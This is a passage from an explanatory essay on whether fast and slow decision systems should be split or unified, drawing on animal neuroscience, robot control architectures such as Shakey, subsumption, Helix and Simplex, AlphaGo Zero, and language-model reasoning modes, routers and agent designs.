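If the same division arose independently in unrelated animals, it is unlikely to be an accident of one lineage's history. Fast escape is a good example. Squid, crayfish and flies also have giant neurons that trigger an escape, although their nervous systems have evolved separately from those of fish for more than 500 million years. The escape movements differ, with squid jetting away, crayfish flicking their tails and flies jumping. Flies have two kinds of take-off, one fast but unsteady and the other slower but more stable. Catherine von Reyn and colleagues found in 2014 that the timing of a single spike in the giant neuron largely determines which one occurs.

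The basal ganglia are less useful for this test. Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours around 500 million years ago, have the same basic circuit as mammals. Both most likely inherited it from a common ancestor, so it counts as one origin rather than two. The circuit may have lasted because it is a good design, or because so much depends on it that evolution can no longer change it. Insects have a structure with a similar role, the central complex, but biologists disagree about whether it evolved independently or from the same ancestral circuit.

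A second kind of evidence would be a division that appears where one system already did the whole job. Seoane describes a possible case in the motor cortex. Opossums seem to have no separate motor cortex, and the area that handles touch, together with deeper centres, controls their movements. A separate motor cortex appears in placental mammals, and it has more areas in our closest relatives. This division is hard to explain as a leftover from an older design, because the older design worked without it. But if the motor cortex carries out choices made elsewhere, it isn't a second decision system.

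Researchers have not yet compared the division between habit and planning across distantly related lineages. Rats, monkeys and people probably inherited it from a common mammalian ancestor, so finding it in all three is roughly equivalent to finding it once. A more informative experiment would give the devaluation test to an octopus or a bee, then test whether one kind of brain damage removes its planning and another removes its habits.

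## What have robot builders learned about one controller and several?

Evolution has to modify existing brains, but robot builders can start from scratch. If builders who are free to choose still use several decision systems, the reason can't be leftovers from an older design. Builders have tried both single and multiple decision systems since the 1960s, though slow computers have often limited their options.

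### A robot that planned first

The Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera and a rangefinder, from 1966 to 1972. Shakey moved between rooms and pushed boxes. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the approach that dominated robotics until about 1985 as *sense-plan-act*. A robot using this approach turns its sensor readings into a model of the world, uses the model to make a plan, and then carries out the plan.

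To make a plan, Shakey's software had to prove that the robot could perform each action, starting from a list of logical statements about rooms, doors and boxes. One such list, printed in Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984), has 170 statements. Planning this way was slow. According to Moravec, in *Shakey the robot* (1998), on a very good day Shakey could make and carry out a plan "over a period of hours". Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Shakey* (2017), doubt that it ever travelled even one kilometre in total.

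Much of Shakey's delay came from slow computers. Feigenbaum notes that the largest machine the team could have bought from one leading maker in 1966 did 250,000 additions a second, while a desktop computer half a century later did about four billion operations a second. By that crude measure, an hour of Shakey's computing would now take less than a quarter of a second. Shakey's slowness is therefore weak evidence against a single planner.

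Gat identifies two problems that have more to do with the design. The world may change while the robot is planning, so the plan no longer fits. If one step has an unexpected result, the robot may also carry out the remaining steps in the wrong situation. When this happened, researchers had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button. Faster computers reduce the first problem but not the second.

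Shakey's own software partly dealt with the second problem. Its routine for going through a door, for example, repeatedly checked a list of conditions and performed the action for the first one that was true. Another program monitored the whole plan. When researchers put a box in front of a door on the planned route in one experiment, it switched to a route through another room without making a new plan. The built-in routines ran only when a plan called for them, so they were closer to subroutines than to rival decision systems, although Nilsson's report compares them to an animal's instincts.

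### Layers without a planner

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed a *subsumption architecture*, which divides the controller by behaviour. The bottom layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and later layers add more ambitious behaviour. Each layer connects sensors to motors, so the bottom layer is a complete controller on its own.

The bottom layer works as follows:

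1. One module uses sonar to map the obstacles around the robot.
2. A second treats each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the forces.
3. If the total is large enough, a module called Runaway sends a command to the module that turns the robot.
4. Separately, another module stops the robot if there is something directly ahead.

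The second layer picks a new direction about every ten seconds. Its Avoid module combines this direction with the total force from the layer below and sends the result to the same turning module. Each command from Avoid replaces any from Runaway for a fixed period, after which Runaway's commands get through again unless Avoid has sent another.

Suppose the second layer has set a heading of north, with a strength of 1, and there is an obstacle two metres to the east. The obstacle pushes west with a strength of 1/2² = 0.25. Runaway alone would send the robot west. Avoid adds the two forces and sends the robot about 14 degrees west of north, so it keeps roughly to its course but gives the obstacle more room. The emergency stop still works, because Avoid's commands don't replace it.

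These layers are separate decision systems by the earlier test. The lower one can control the robot by itself, the two calculate a direction differently, and they can produce different directions at the same moment. Arbitration is a fixed rule about which layer's command gets through, and no part of the robot compares the two directions to see which is better.

Brooks's robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for several hours without hitting anything, although people near it took care to walk slowly. When only the bottom layer was running, two people could herd it through doorways. The robot also keeps working when an upper layer is too slow to produce a command, because the lower layer's command still gets through.

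But Brooks had listed eight levels of ability and finished only the first two, with a third under way. The fourth was building a map and planning routes, and the seventh was planning how to change the world. The unfinished third layer, which chose distant places to visit, shows why planning matters. A sonar error could make the robot choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then cancelled out, and the robot stopped. Another module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal, which got it moving again but didn't find a way round the wall.

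According to Gat, the approach reached its peak with Herbert, a robot that looked for drink cans in offices and brought them back. There is no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a mistake. Gat quotes a critique by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had built such a controller. They found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. They also found that very similar situations could call for different actions depending on the context, and that a lower layer should sometimes override a higher one.

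### The three-layer compromise

By the early 1990s, at least three groups, working more or less independently, had combined reaction with planning in much the same way. Gat's version has these layers:

| Layer | Job | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Links sensors to motors in simple behaviours, such as following a wall | Almost nothing |
| Sequencer | Selects which behaviour should run now | What has happened so far |
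| Deliberator | Plans and does other slow searches | Predictions about the future |

The layers differ in what they store because stored information can go out of date. A controller that reacts only to its current readings can't be misled by old information, but it may hit a wall that its sonar briefly fails to detect. A robot that stores the wall's position avoids this, but it may also rely on the stored position of something that has since moved.

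Gat's main example is Alfred, which competed in a 1993 robot contest. One event put it in a maze with a complete map but no information about its location. Its controller followed the walls, its sequencer recorded each turn, and its deliberator compared the series of turns with the map until only one location fitted. Alfred then searched for a coffeepot and delivered it, with some help because it had no sensor that could detect one. It was the only robot to complete the event, although one person had written all the contest software in three days. The deliberator used only simple exhaustive searches, which were fast enough because the maze was small.

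Two robots can each have three layers but different numbers of decision systems. In Gat's design, the sequencer can query the deliberator and decides how to use the answer, so the deliberator may only supply advice. In 3T, a related design, the deliberator produces a plan for the sequencer to carry out, so the deliberator makes more of the choices.

Gat's argument for three layers was practical rather than theoretical. If the world changed slowly enough, or a planner were fast enough, the controller could contain the planner, which would bring back sense-plan-act. But Gat claimed that nobody had been able to build such a planner for realistic surroundings. Gat also suspected that some researchers had held out for one design or the other because they believed intelligence came from a "single, simple, elegant mechanism".

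### Why balance can't wait

Neural networks have since replaced most of the hand-written rules in the leading designs, but speed remains a problem. A standing robot is like a stick balanced on its end. Once it is falling, its lean grows in a time *t* by a factor of about

$$e^{t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{h/g}$$

where *h* is the height of its centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 metres, *τ* is about 0.3 seconds. With one correction a second, the lean could grow 27-fold between corrections. With eight a second it would grow by about half, and with 200 a second by less than 2 per cent.

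Gripping requires equally fast control. An object that slips out of a robot's grip falls *gt*²/2 in time *t*, which is 7.7 centimetres in 1/8 of a second but only about a tenth of a millimetre in 1/200 of a second.

In February 2025 the robot company Figure announced Helix, a controller for the upper body of a humanoid robot that consists of two neural networks. The slower one, which Figure calls System 2, is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It takes in camera images and a spoken or written request, and runs seven to nine times a second. It summarises what the robot should do in a single list of numbers, called a latent vector, and passes this to the faster network, System 1. System 1 has 80 million parameters and runs 200 times a second. It combines the most recent vector with new camera images to set targets for the wrists, fingers,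 torso and head.

The fast network therefore receives a new vector every 111 to 143 milliseconds and sends a movement command every 5 milliseconds, or 22 to 29 commands per vector. If a cup shifts as the hand reaches for it, the fast network can adjust the hand long before the slow one has processed the change.

Memory speed explains why Figure couldn't easily run the large model at the higher rate. At two bytes per parameter, the large model occupies 14 gigabytes, and the processor has to read nearly all of it from memory each time the model runs. Running it 200 times a second would mean reading about 2,800 gigabytes a second. Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that NVIDIA released in 2025, can read 273 gigabytes a second. It would need at least 51 milliseconds to run the large model once, but less than one millisecond for the small model. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut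 the large model's time to about 13 milliseconds, which is still too slow for 200 runs a second. This limit comes from current hardware, so it could disappear, as Shakey's did.

Helix 02, which Figure announced in January 2026, controls the robot's whole body, including the legs. It adds a third network, System 0, which has ten million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced and its movements coordinated. Figure trained System 0 on recordings of human movement and in simulation, and says the network replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code. Figure's announcements describe demonstrations, such as emptying and loading a dishwasher, but don't compare the design with a single network on the same task.

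NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has a similar division. About 1.3 billion of its 2.2 billion parameters belong to a vision-language model that runs ten times a second. A second network uses that model's internal description of the scene to produce 120 movement commands a second. It starts with random movements and refines them in four steps into a sequence of 16 commands.

The robot carries out 120 commands a second, but it takes in new information much less often. According to NVIDIA's paper, producing a sequence of 16 commands takes about 64 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, so the robot can't start a new sequence more than about 16 times a second. Each sequence lasts 133 milliseconds at the stated rate. If the cup moves just after the robot has produced a sequence, the remaining commands won't take this into account unless a new sequence replaces them. A fast response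 to a slip therefore depends on how often the robot takes in new information.

### One network instead

Sending commands in sequences also makes a single large network more practical. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was a vision-language model that produced movements the same way it produced words. The largest version had 55 billion parameters and could choose only one to three actions a second. In 2025 Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang changed OpenVLA, a smaller model of this kind, to produce several actions at once instead of building each from a series of word-like units. With this and other changes, it generated actions 26 times as fast, and its average success on a standard set of simulated tasks rose from 76.5 to 97.1 per cent. The speed came from changing the form of the output, without adding a second network that ran at its own rate.

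Karl Pertsch and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence made a closer comparison in 2025, between two versions of the same robot model. In one, the large language network produced the movements itself, piece by piece. In the other, a smaller set of 300 million parameters produced them, using what the language network had computed. The two performed about equally well, and the first version was much quicker to train. But it took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, while the second took about 100.

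That difference should matter mainly when things move, and Jianke Zhang and colleagues found this in 2024. They compared a single vision-language model that chose every action with HiRT, a design in which a slow model guides a small, fast network. On tasks in which nothing moved by itself, HiRT doubled the rate of control but succeeded about as often as the single model. On tasks with moving objects, HiRT succeeded 75 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for the single model.

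Another Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, does both the slow and the fast part itself. It first writes itself a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements. In 2025 tests on household tasks, the full model did best, followed by a version that had learned to write such instructions during training but skipped that step when it acted. Much of the benefit of the slow step therefore seems to have come from what the model learned in training, which it could use without taking the step.

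Some newer designs move further towards a single network. DreamZero, which NVIDIA researchers described in early 2026, uses a single 14-billion-parameter model to predict both what the camera will see next and what the robot should do. After the researchers sped it up, it could respond to new images about seven times a second. NVIDIA has since previewed a successor to its GR00T models based on this work.

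Even a robot with one network usually has a second controller that carries out the network's commands. The network might specify that the elbow should bend to 40 degrees, and a simple feedback loop, often running hundreds of times a second, then adjusts the motor until the elbow gets there. Because the loop doesn't choose what the arm should do, a designer who wants a unified architecture can keep the loop.

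### Do two networks make two decision systems?

The textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* compares the levels of a layered controller with System 1 and System 2 in people. The companies Figure and NVIDIA use those names for their networks. Since they borrowed the names from psychology, the resemblance is not independent evidence that people and robots both need two systems.

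By the earlier test, the two networks in the original Helix are probably one decision system, because neither could govern behaviour without the other. The slow network chooses which object the robot should pick up but can't move the robot. The fast network determines how to pick it up, but it has learned to act only with a vector from the slow one. Their inputs partly differ, because the fast network has newer images.

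One could check this by fixing the slow network's vector at a neutral value and watching the robot. If it still did something sensible, such as putting down what it was holding, there would be a better case for calling the fast network a decision system. One could also watch what the fast network does when the vector is out of date. If it followed the cup when the cup moved, it would still be carrying out the old choice, whereas dropping the cup to catch a falling plate would be a choice of its own.

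Figure trained both networks together to reduce a single measure of error, so there is little reason to describe them as having different goals. But they may still be two procedures, because training procedures together doesn't necessarily merge them. In 2025 Hao Chen and colleagues went further with their robot model, Fast-in-Slow. They built its fast part out of the last few layers of its slow part, so that the two shared parameters, and reported higher success rates than earlier designs. Sharing parameters makes it harder to say where one part ends and the other begins, but it doesn't determine whether each part can choose an action by itself.

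The balance network in Helix 02 is a stronger candidate for a second system. Figure trained it separately, and if it can keep the robot upright after a push without waiting for the other networks, it has its own trigger and can act alone. It would then resemble the bottom layer of Brooks's robot. Whether shifting weight to stay upright counts as choosing an action depends on how finely one describes the robot's behaviour.

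### A simple controller in reserve

A second controller can also be useful when the first is fast and performs well, because nobody can prove that the first will never do something dangerous. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture* for this problem. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple one, which engineers can verify thoroughly, stands by, and a monitor gives it control before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from.

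Take a delivery robot that is approaching a shelf at speed *v*. Its complex controller can accelerate by at most *a*, its simple controller can only brake, at a rate *b*, and the monitor checks the situation every *T* seconds. The complex controller may stay in charge until the next check only if the distance *d* to the shelf satisfies

$$d > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the furthest the robot could travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and can brake at 2. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, it has to intervene about 1.31 metres from the shelf. If it checks every hundredth of a second, it can wait until 1.03 metres. As long as the measurements and the brakes are as good as the engineers assumed,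 the robot can't hit the shelf, whatever the complex controller does.

Such a robot has two decision systems by the criterion for arbitration, since the monitor only checks whether braking would still work and doesn't weigh the controllers' actions against each other. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as a practical example of the general idea. Its flight computers have a sophisticated main controller and a simpler second one based on the older 747's.

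Sha also explained why it can be better to have one simple backup than several complex ones. In his model, the chance that a program runs for a given period without failing is

$$R = e^{-kC/E}$$

where *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort engineers put into it, and *k* is a constant. Suppose that *kC/E* is 0.1 if all the effort goes into one complex controller, so it has about a 90 per cent chance of working throughout. If the engineers write three versions with a third of the effort each and let the majority decide, each version has a 74 per cent chance. Even if the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two work is only 83 per cent. If the engineers instead spend half their effort on a simple controller with a tenth of the complexity, that controller has a 98 per cent chance of working. The complex controller will now fail more often, but its failures need not be dangerous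 if the monitor also works.

Engineers can't establish that the delivery robot's complex controller is always right, so it is worth adding a brake whose behaviour they can establish. This holds even though the brake is worse at delivering parcels and will sometimes stop the robot when the complex controller would have steered safely round the shelf. The design argument leaves no room for this benefit, because in it a second procedure that disagreed with the best one could only make things worse.

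This works best for machines that have a simple way to become safe. A robot on wheels can stop, but a humanoid that cuts power to its motors mid-stride will fall, perhaps on someone. Its backup controller has to keep it balanced at least until it can sit or kneel. A balance network like the one in Helix 02 might be able to do that, but a network with ten million learned parameters is much harder to verify than a rule for when to brake.

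## Should one AI model both answer at once and reason at length?

A humanoid robot needs a fast controller because it falls over if it waits too long. A program that plays a board game or answers questions has more time, so its builders can choose between one network and several for reasons other than speed. Whether one network should do several jobs is a separate question from whether the program should think ahead before it acts. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured the effects of both choices in its Go program AlphaGo Zero.

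### One network, with and without search

The first AlphaGo programs, which beat the European Go champion in 2015 and the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, contained two neural networks. A *policy network* gave each possible move a probability, and a *value network* estimated who would win from a given position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced a successor in which one network produces both outputs.

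To find out what the merger contributed, they trained four networks on the same set of games. Two designs kept policy and value apart and two combined them, and within each pair one used an older internal structure and the other a newer one. Each then played with the same search program and five seconds per move. Combining policy and value added around 600 points on the Elo scale, about as much as the newer structure did. If one player is *d* points ahead of another, the standard Elo formula puts its chance of winning at

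$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 600 means winning about 97 per cent.

The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. Silver and colleagues attribute the gain partly to saved computation, but mainly to the network having to find one representation of the board that served both purposes. The songbirds discussed earlier needed two kinds of memory because their tasks required conflicting rules, but choosing a move and judging a position seem to draw on much the same knowledge.

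Removing the search had the opposite effect. Silver and colleagues entered the final network in a tournament as a player of its own, which simply chose the move with the highest probability:

| Program | Searches ahead | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which also learned from human games | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
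| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

By the rating formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would beat the full program about once in 210,000 games, though the formula is unreliable for gaps this large. But the network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched ahead on 176 graphics processors.

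### How search trains the network that guides it

The network could play this well without searching because it had learned from millions of searches. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the search stores the network's probability *P*, the number of times *N* it has tried the move, and the average value *Q* of the positions the move led to. It repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of

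$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates the averages for the moves that led there. In training it did this 1,600 times for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The more often the search has tried a move, the more likely the program is to play it.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. After nine visits to A, the fraction in A's bonus has fallen to 0.6/10 = 0.06, while B's is still 0.3, so the search tries B unless A has a clearly better average. If B turns out well, the search keeps returning to it and might end with 1,100 visits to B, 400 to A and 100 to C, which amounts to a preference of 69 per cent for B, 25 for A and 6 for C.

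Training then changes the network so that its own probabilities *p* move towards the search's preferences *π*, and its predicted result *v* moves towards the actual result *z*. It does this by reducing

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

together with a small term that discourages large parameters. The next time a similar position arises, the network favours B from the start, and the search can spend its visits on better lines of play. Google DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming its own teacher.

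By the definition used here, AlphaGo Zero has one decision system during a game, because the search makes every choice and the network only supplies suggestions and evaluations. The program searches before every move, so it never has to decide whether to think. A language model receives everything from greetings to research problems, so its developers have to decide when it should think and for how long.

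### Reasoning as longer text

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and runs its network once for each. It can reason at length by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, because each step becomes part of the input for the next. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to do this, and offered it alongside faster models that answered directly. Developers then had to decide whether to keep the two kinds of model separate or combine them into one.

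Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced a single model that could either answer almost immediately or think first. Developers can limit its thinking to any number of tokens up to 128,000. Thinking tokens have the same price as other output, $15 per million, so a 500-token answer costs 0.75 cents and a response that used all 128,000 tokens would cost $1.92.

Because only the length of the thinking changes, this is adjustable effort, and the model has one decision system.

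Anthropic's main reason for using one model was an analogy with people, who use a single brain for both quick responses and deep reflection. A spokesperson quoted in IBM's *Think smart, not hard* said that people "don't have two separate brains". But rats also have a single brain, and it seems to contain separate systems for habit and planning. The analogy supports putting both abilities in one model but doesn't show that they should work by the same method. Anthropic's other reason, that one model is more convenient to use, doesn't depend on the analogy.

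Besides reasoning for longer, a model can use more computing by attempting a problem several times. On a test of real software repairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.7 per cent of 489 problems with one attempt each and no extended thinking. Anthropic raised this to 70.3 per cent by having the model make several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke existing tests, and using a second model to score the rest. The second model compares the remaining answers on their merits, so by the criterion for arbitration it makes the final choice.

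### A router between two models

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, presented separate models as one product. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a "unified system" with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a *router* that chooses between them. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct.

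According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the aim was that people would no longer have to choose the right model for a task. OpenAI presented the router as temporary, since it planned to combine both abilities in a single model "in the near future". GPT-5 had several decision systems by the earlier criterion, because the router never evaluated answers.

An arbiter is another part that can fail, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router malfunctioned at launch. The router also increased the use of reasoning, which people had previously had to select themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showing that use of reasoning models rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers.

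A simple calculation shows why this was expensive. Suppose these percentages also applied to questions, and a reasoned answer costs ten times as much to produce as a quick one. The cost of answering 100 questions from free users would rise from that of 109 quick answers to that of 163, an increase of about half. For Plus users, it would nearly double, from 163 to 316.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting. OpenAI told *WIRED* that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Both explanations may be true. Waiting for a reasoned answer is annoying even when it's free, and many questions don't need one.

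The Decoder adds that the change removed a safety feature, because the router had been sending conversations with signs of distress to models better able to handle them. That loss may have been smaller than it sounds, since an October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* reports that an updated fast model handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model, and that the router now sent them to the fast model. The evidence for equal performance is OpenAI's own assessment.

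The plan for a single model took longer than "the near future" suggests. In March 2026 OpenAI was still releasing GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking as separate models in ChatGPT. The thinking models also had adjustable effort settings. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the usual thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the extended thinking setting by mistake and restored it in February.

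### A hybrid that its developers split

Alibaba's Qwen team moved from one model to two. Its Qwen3 models, from April 2025, could answer directly or reason first. In July the team announced that, after talking with its users, it would stop making hybrids and train separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" models to get the best quality from each. For its largest model, with 235 billion parameters, it published these scores on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

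| | Hybrid, April 2025 | Separate models, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 24.7% | 70.3% |
| Reasoning first | 81.5% | 92.3% |

Both scores improved, but the July models also benefited from further work on training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the split. The direct model can also write out its reasoning as part of an answer. If it learned to do more of that, some of its large gain came from that reasoning.

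Separate training could help for the same reason that separate memories help songbirds. A hybrid language model has to give two different kinds of response to the same question, depending on a setting. Training it to reason for pages may make its quick answers wordy, and training it to be brief may cut its reasoning short. The policy and value outputs in Go don't compete in this way because they estimate different things about the same position.

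In August 2025, a month after Qwen's announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek did the reverse and replaced its separate fast and reasoning models with one hybrid, V3.1. None of these announcements includes a controlled comparison like the one for AlphaGo Zero, in which a shared network and a separate pair had the same data and training, so they show that both designs can work but not which is better.

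### What is known about the models of late 2026

OpenAI began introducing GPT-6 in ordinary chats on 7 October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Most paying users get GPT-6 Sol, which has reasoning settings from Instant to Extra High, and free users get GPT-6 Luna. The highest setting, Pro, uses a separate model, GPT-6 Astra. One named model, Sol, therefore seems to cover the range that GPT-5 had divided between two.

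OpenAI doesn't say in these notes whether Instant and Extra High use the same parameters. "GPT-5" was one name for several networks, and "GPT-6 Sol" could be too. A menu of settings is weak evidence of a single network, since the control marked "effort" on the earlier box switched between a memory and a calculator. Anyone can check this directly if the developer publishes the model's parameters, but users of a closed model see only its behaviour. If quality jumped sharply between two neighbouring settings, they would have some reason to suspect a change of network.

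GPT-6 can also begin an answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and later add what it finds. It can therefore start to act before it has finished deliberating, much as the walker jumps before she has identified the stick. OpenAI's description is consistent with either one network that switches between answering and thinking or a fast model that writes the opening while a slower one works.

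### Small models for routine choices

Developers also use language models as *agents*, which carry out a task over many steps using tools, websites or other software. Many steps only require a choice from a short list, such as which search result to open. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) surveys models that make such choices in one or a few passes through a network, without writing any text. These models can take 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a large language model typically takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. Roitman cautions that these gaps depend on model size, hardware and input length.

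A common arrangement lets the fast model decide when it is confident and passes the decision to a large model otherwise. If the large model costs 100 times as much to run and handles half the decisions, the average cost is 49 per cent lower than using the large model alone. The saving is not the full 50 per cent because the fast model still runs every time. The loss of accuracy depends on the task and on how well the fast model's confidence predicts whether it is right.

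*Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three kinds of task, using agents that follow *skills*, which are written instructions for a type of job. The researchers turned the instructions into programs in which ordinary code performs the fixed steps, a large model does any open-ended writing, and a small model with 4 billion parameters can choose among listed options. In 1,072 public skills, such choices made up 64.5 per cent of the decision points.

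These are the results with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash as the large model. The first two columns give the percentage of tasks the agent completed, and the third gives a score out of 100.

| | Customer service | Household tasks | Shopping | Average cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model reads the instructions | 55.2 | 82.8 | 54.9 | – |
| Program, large model makes every choice | 83.2 | 96.3 | 66.9 | 81% |
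| Program, small model makes choices when confident | 84.3 | 95.5 | 68.1 | 89% |
| Program, small model makes every choice | 84.3 | 40.3 | 66.3 | 95% |

Most of the saving comes from turning the instructions into a program, which doesn't depend on having two models. With GPT-6 Sol as the large model, adding the small one raised the average saving from 71 to 82 per cent, removing about two-fifths of the remaining cost. It lowered performance by only 0.2 points on average.

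How much a small, fast model can save depends on how much of the cost comes from choices it can make. In customer service, the program that used only the large model cost 14 per cent as much as the original agent. Choices among options accounted for 4 of those 14 percentage points, so even a free and perfect small model would have left the other 10 points almost unchanged.

The switch is a confidence threshold. The small model gives each option a probability and makes the choice only if the highest probability is above the threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold by running 50 practice episodes for each type of task and picking the lowest value at which the small model agreed with the large one at least 95 per cent of the time. The threshold therefore reflects how likely the small model is to agree with the large one, even when the large one is wrong. A single threshold set on unrelated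 tasks did almost as well, saving 87 per cent.

Without a threshold, the small model made every choice in the household tasks, and the success rate fell from 96.3 to 40.3 per cent. In a long task, one wrong choice can spoil everything that follows. If an agent had to get 20 choices right in a row, it would have an 82 per cent chance of success with 99 per cent accuracy on each choice, but only a 36 per cent chance with 95 per cent accuracy. With the threshold, the small model made half of the household choices and agreed with the large model on 92.4 per cent of them. It would have agreed on only 68.2 per cent if that half had been picked at random.

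A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 100 per cent on the right option, which tends to make a network overconfident on unfamiliar problems. Li and colleagues used a softer target, which with four options is 92.5 per cent for the right one and 2.5 per cent for each of the others. This barely changed the small model's accuracy. But among the choices it was confident enough to make, average agreement with the reference answers rose from 92.4 to 97.7 per cent, so its confidence had become a better guide to which choices to leave to the large model.

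However, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Naman Vats in which, according to its subtitle, small models of this kind raised an agent's cost without improving its success.

### A web agent with two modes

Both previous designs use separate networks for the fast and slow parts. In *Cognitive Duality for Adaptive Web Agents*, Liu, Zhang and Hu (2025) also tested one network in both roles. Their agent, CogniWeb, performs tasks on websites, such as finding discounted items in a shop. Its fast mode outputs an action directly, while its slow mode uses summaries of past attempts and up to ten earlier actions, and writes out its reasoning.

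The switch combines two methods. A language model decides between the modes with the help of a few examples, such as using slow mode to fill in a search box on a map. Fixed rules also start slow mode when the agent has repeated an action three times without success or has reached an invalid state. On a set of 812 tasks the results were:

| Fast mode | Slow mode | Success | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
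| Small model | GPT-4o | 44.0% | 394 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 42.0% | 387 |
| None | GPT-4o | 46.1% | 1,504 |
| GPT-4o | None | 15.6% | 168 |

Using both modes takes about three-quarters fewer tokens than slow mode alone and lowers the success rate by about two percentage points. It also uses the fewest tokens per success, about 900, compared with about 1,070 for fast mode alone and 3,270 for slow mode alone. Fast mode alone uses more tokens per success than both modes together because so many of its attempts fail.

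GPT-4o in both modes did about as well as the pair of different models, and with 812 tasks, a two-point difference could easily be chance. So in this experiment the benefit came from varying how the agent reasoned. The second network was smaller and cheaper to run but otherwise added little.

The summaries of past attempts mattered more than the number of modes. Without them, slow mode alone succeeded only 22.4 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues ran the tasks twice, and in their published procedure the agent can see its score when it writes each summary. The second round may therefore have benefited from feedback that a user wouldn't normally give.

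### Could a trained network have a weak will?

So far designers have decided where the fast and slow processes go. Alexander, in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, conjectures that training could produce the division by itself. Developers train a network by *gradient descent*, repeatedly making small changes to its parameters that reduce its errors. He suggests that the network would first learn something like reflexes, because they are useful straight away. A planner might form later on top of them. It would be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the network would also learn a policy for choosing between them, which would at first favour the reflexes.

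With enough training the planner should gain control, but Alexander suggests that developers may stop before then. The network might work out that one action was best and still take another, as people do when they act against their own judgement. Many accounts of dangerous AI assume that a system will pursue its goal single-mindedly, but he thinks weak-willed AIs may arrive before any such system. He derives this from a tentative theory of human willpower and presents no experiments.

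AlphaGo Zero gives the idea slight support. After three hours of training, it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and only later learned to balance several battles across the board. It also learned late about ladders, long forced sequences that human players learn early. But programmers had built in the search from the start, so this shows only that a network can acquire short-sighted knowledge before far-sighted knowledge.

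An experiment with a learned planner suggests that planning can also come before quick responses. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Mohammad Taufeeque and Adam Gleave (2024), in *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, studied a network that had learned a box-pushing puzzle with no built-in search. Giving it extra computing steps before its first move helped it solve more levels, which suggests that it used the time to plan. This benefit appeared early in training and then slowly faded on the easier levels. With practice, quicker responses seem to have replaced planning on those levels, as habit replaces planning in rats.

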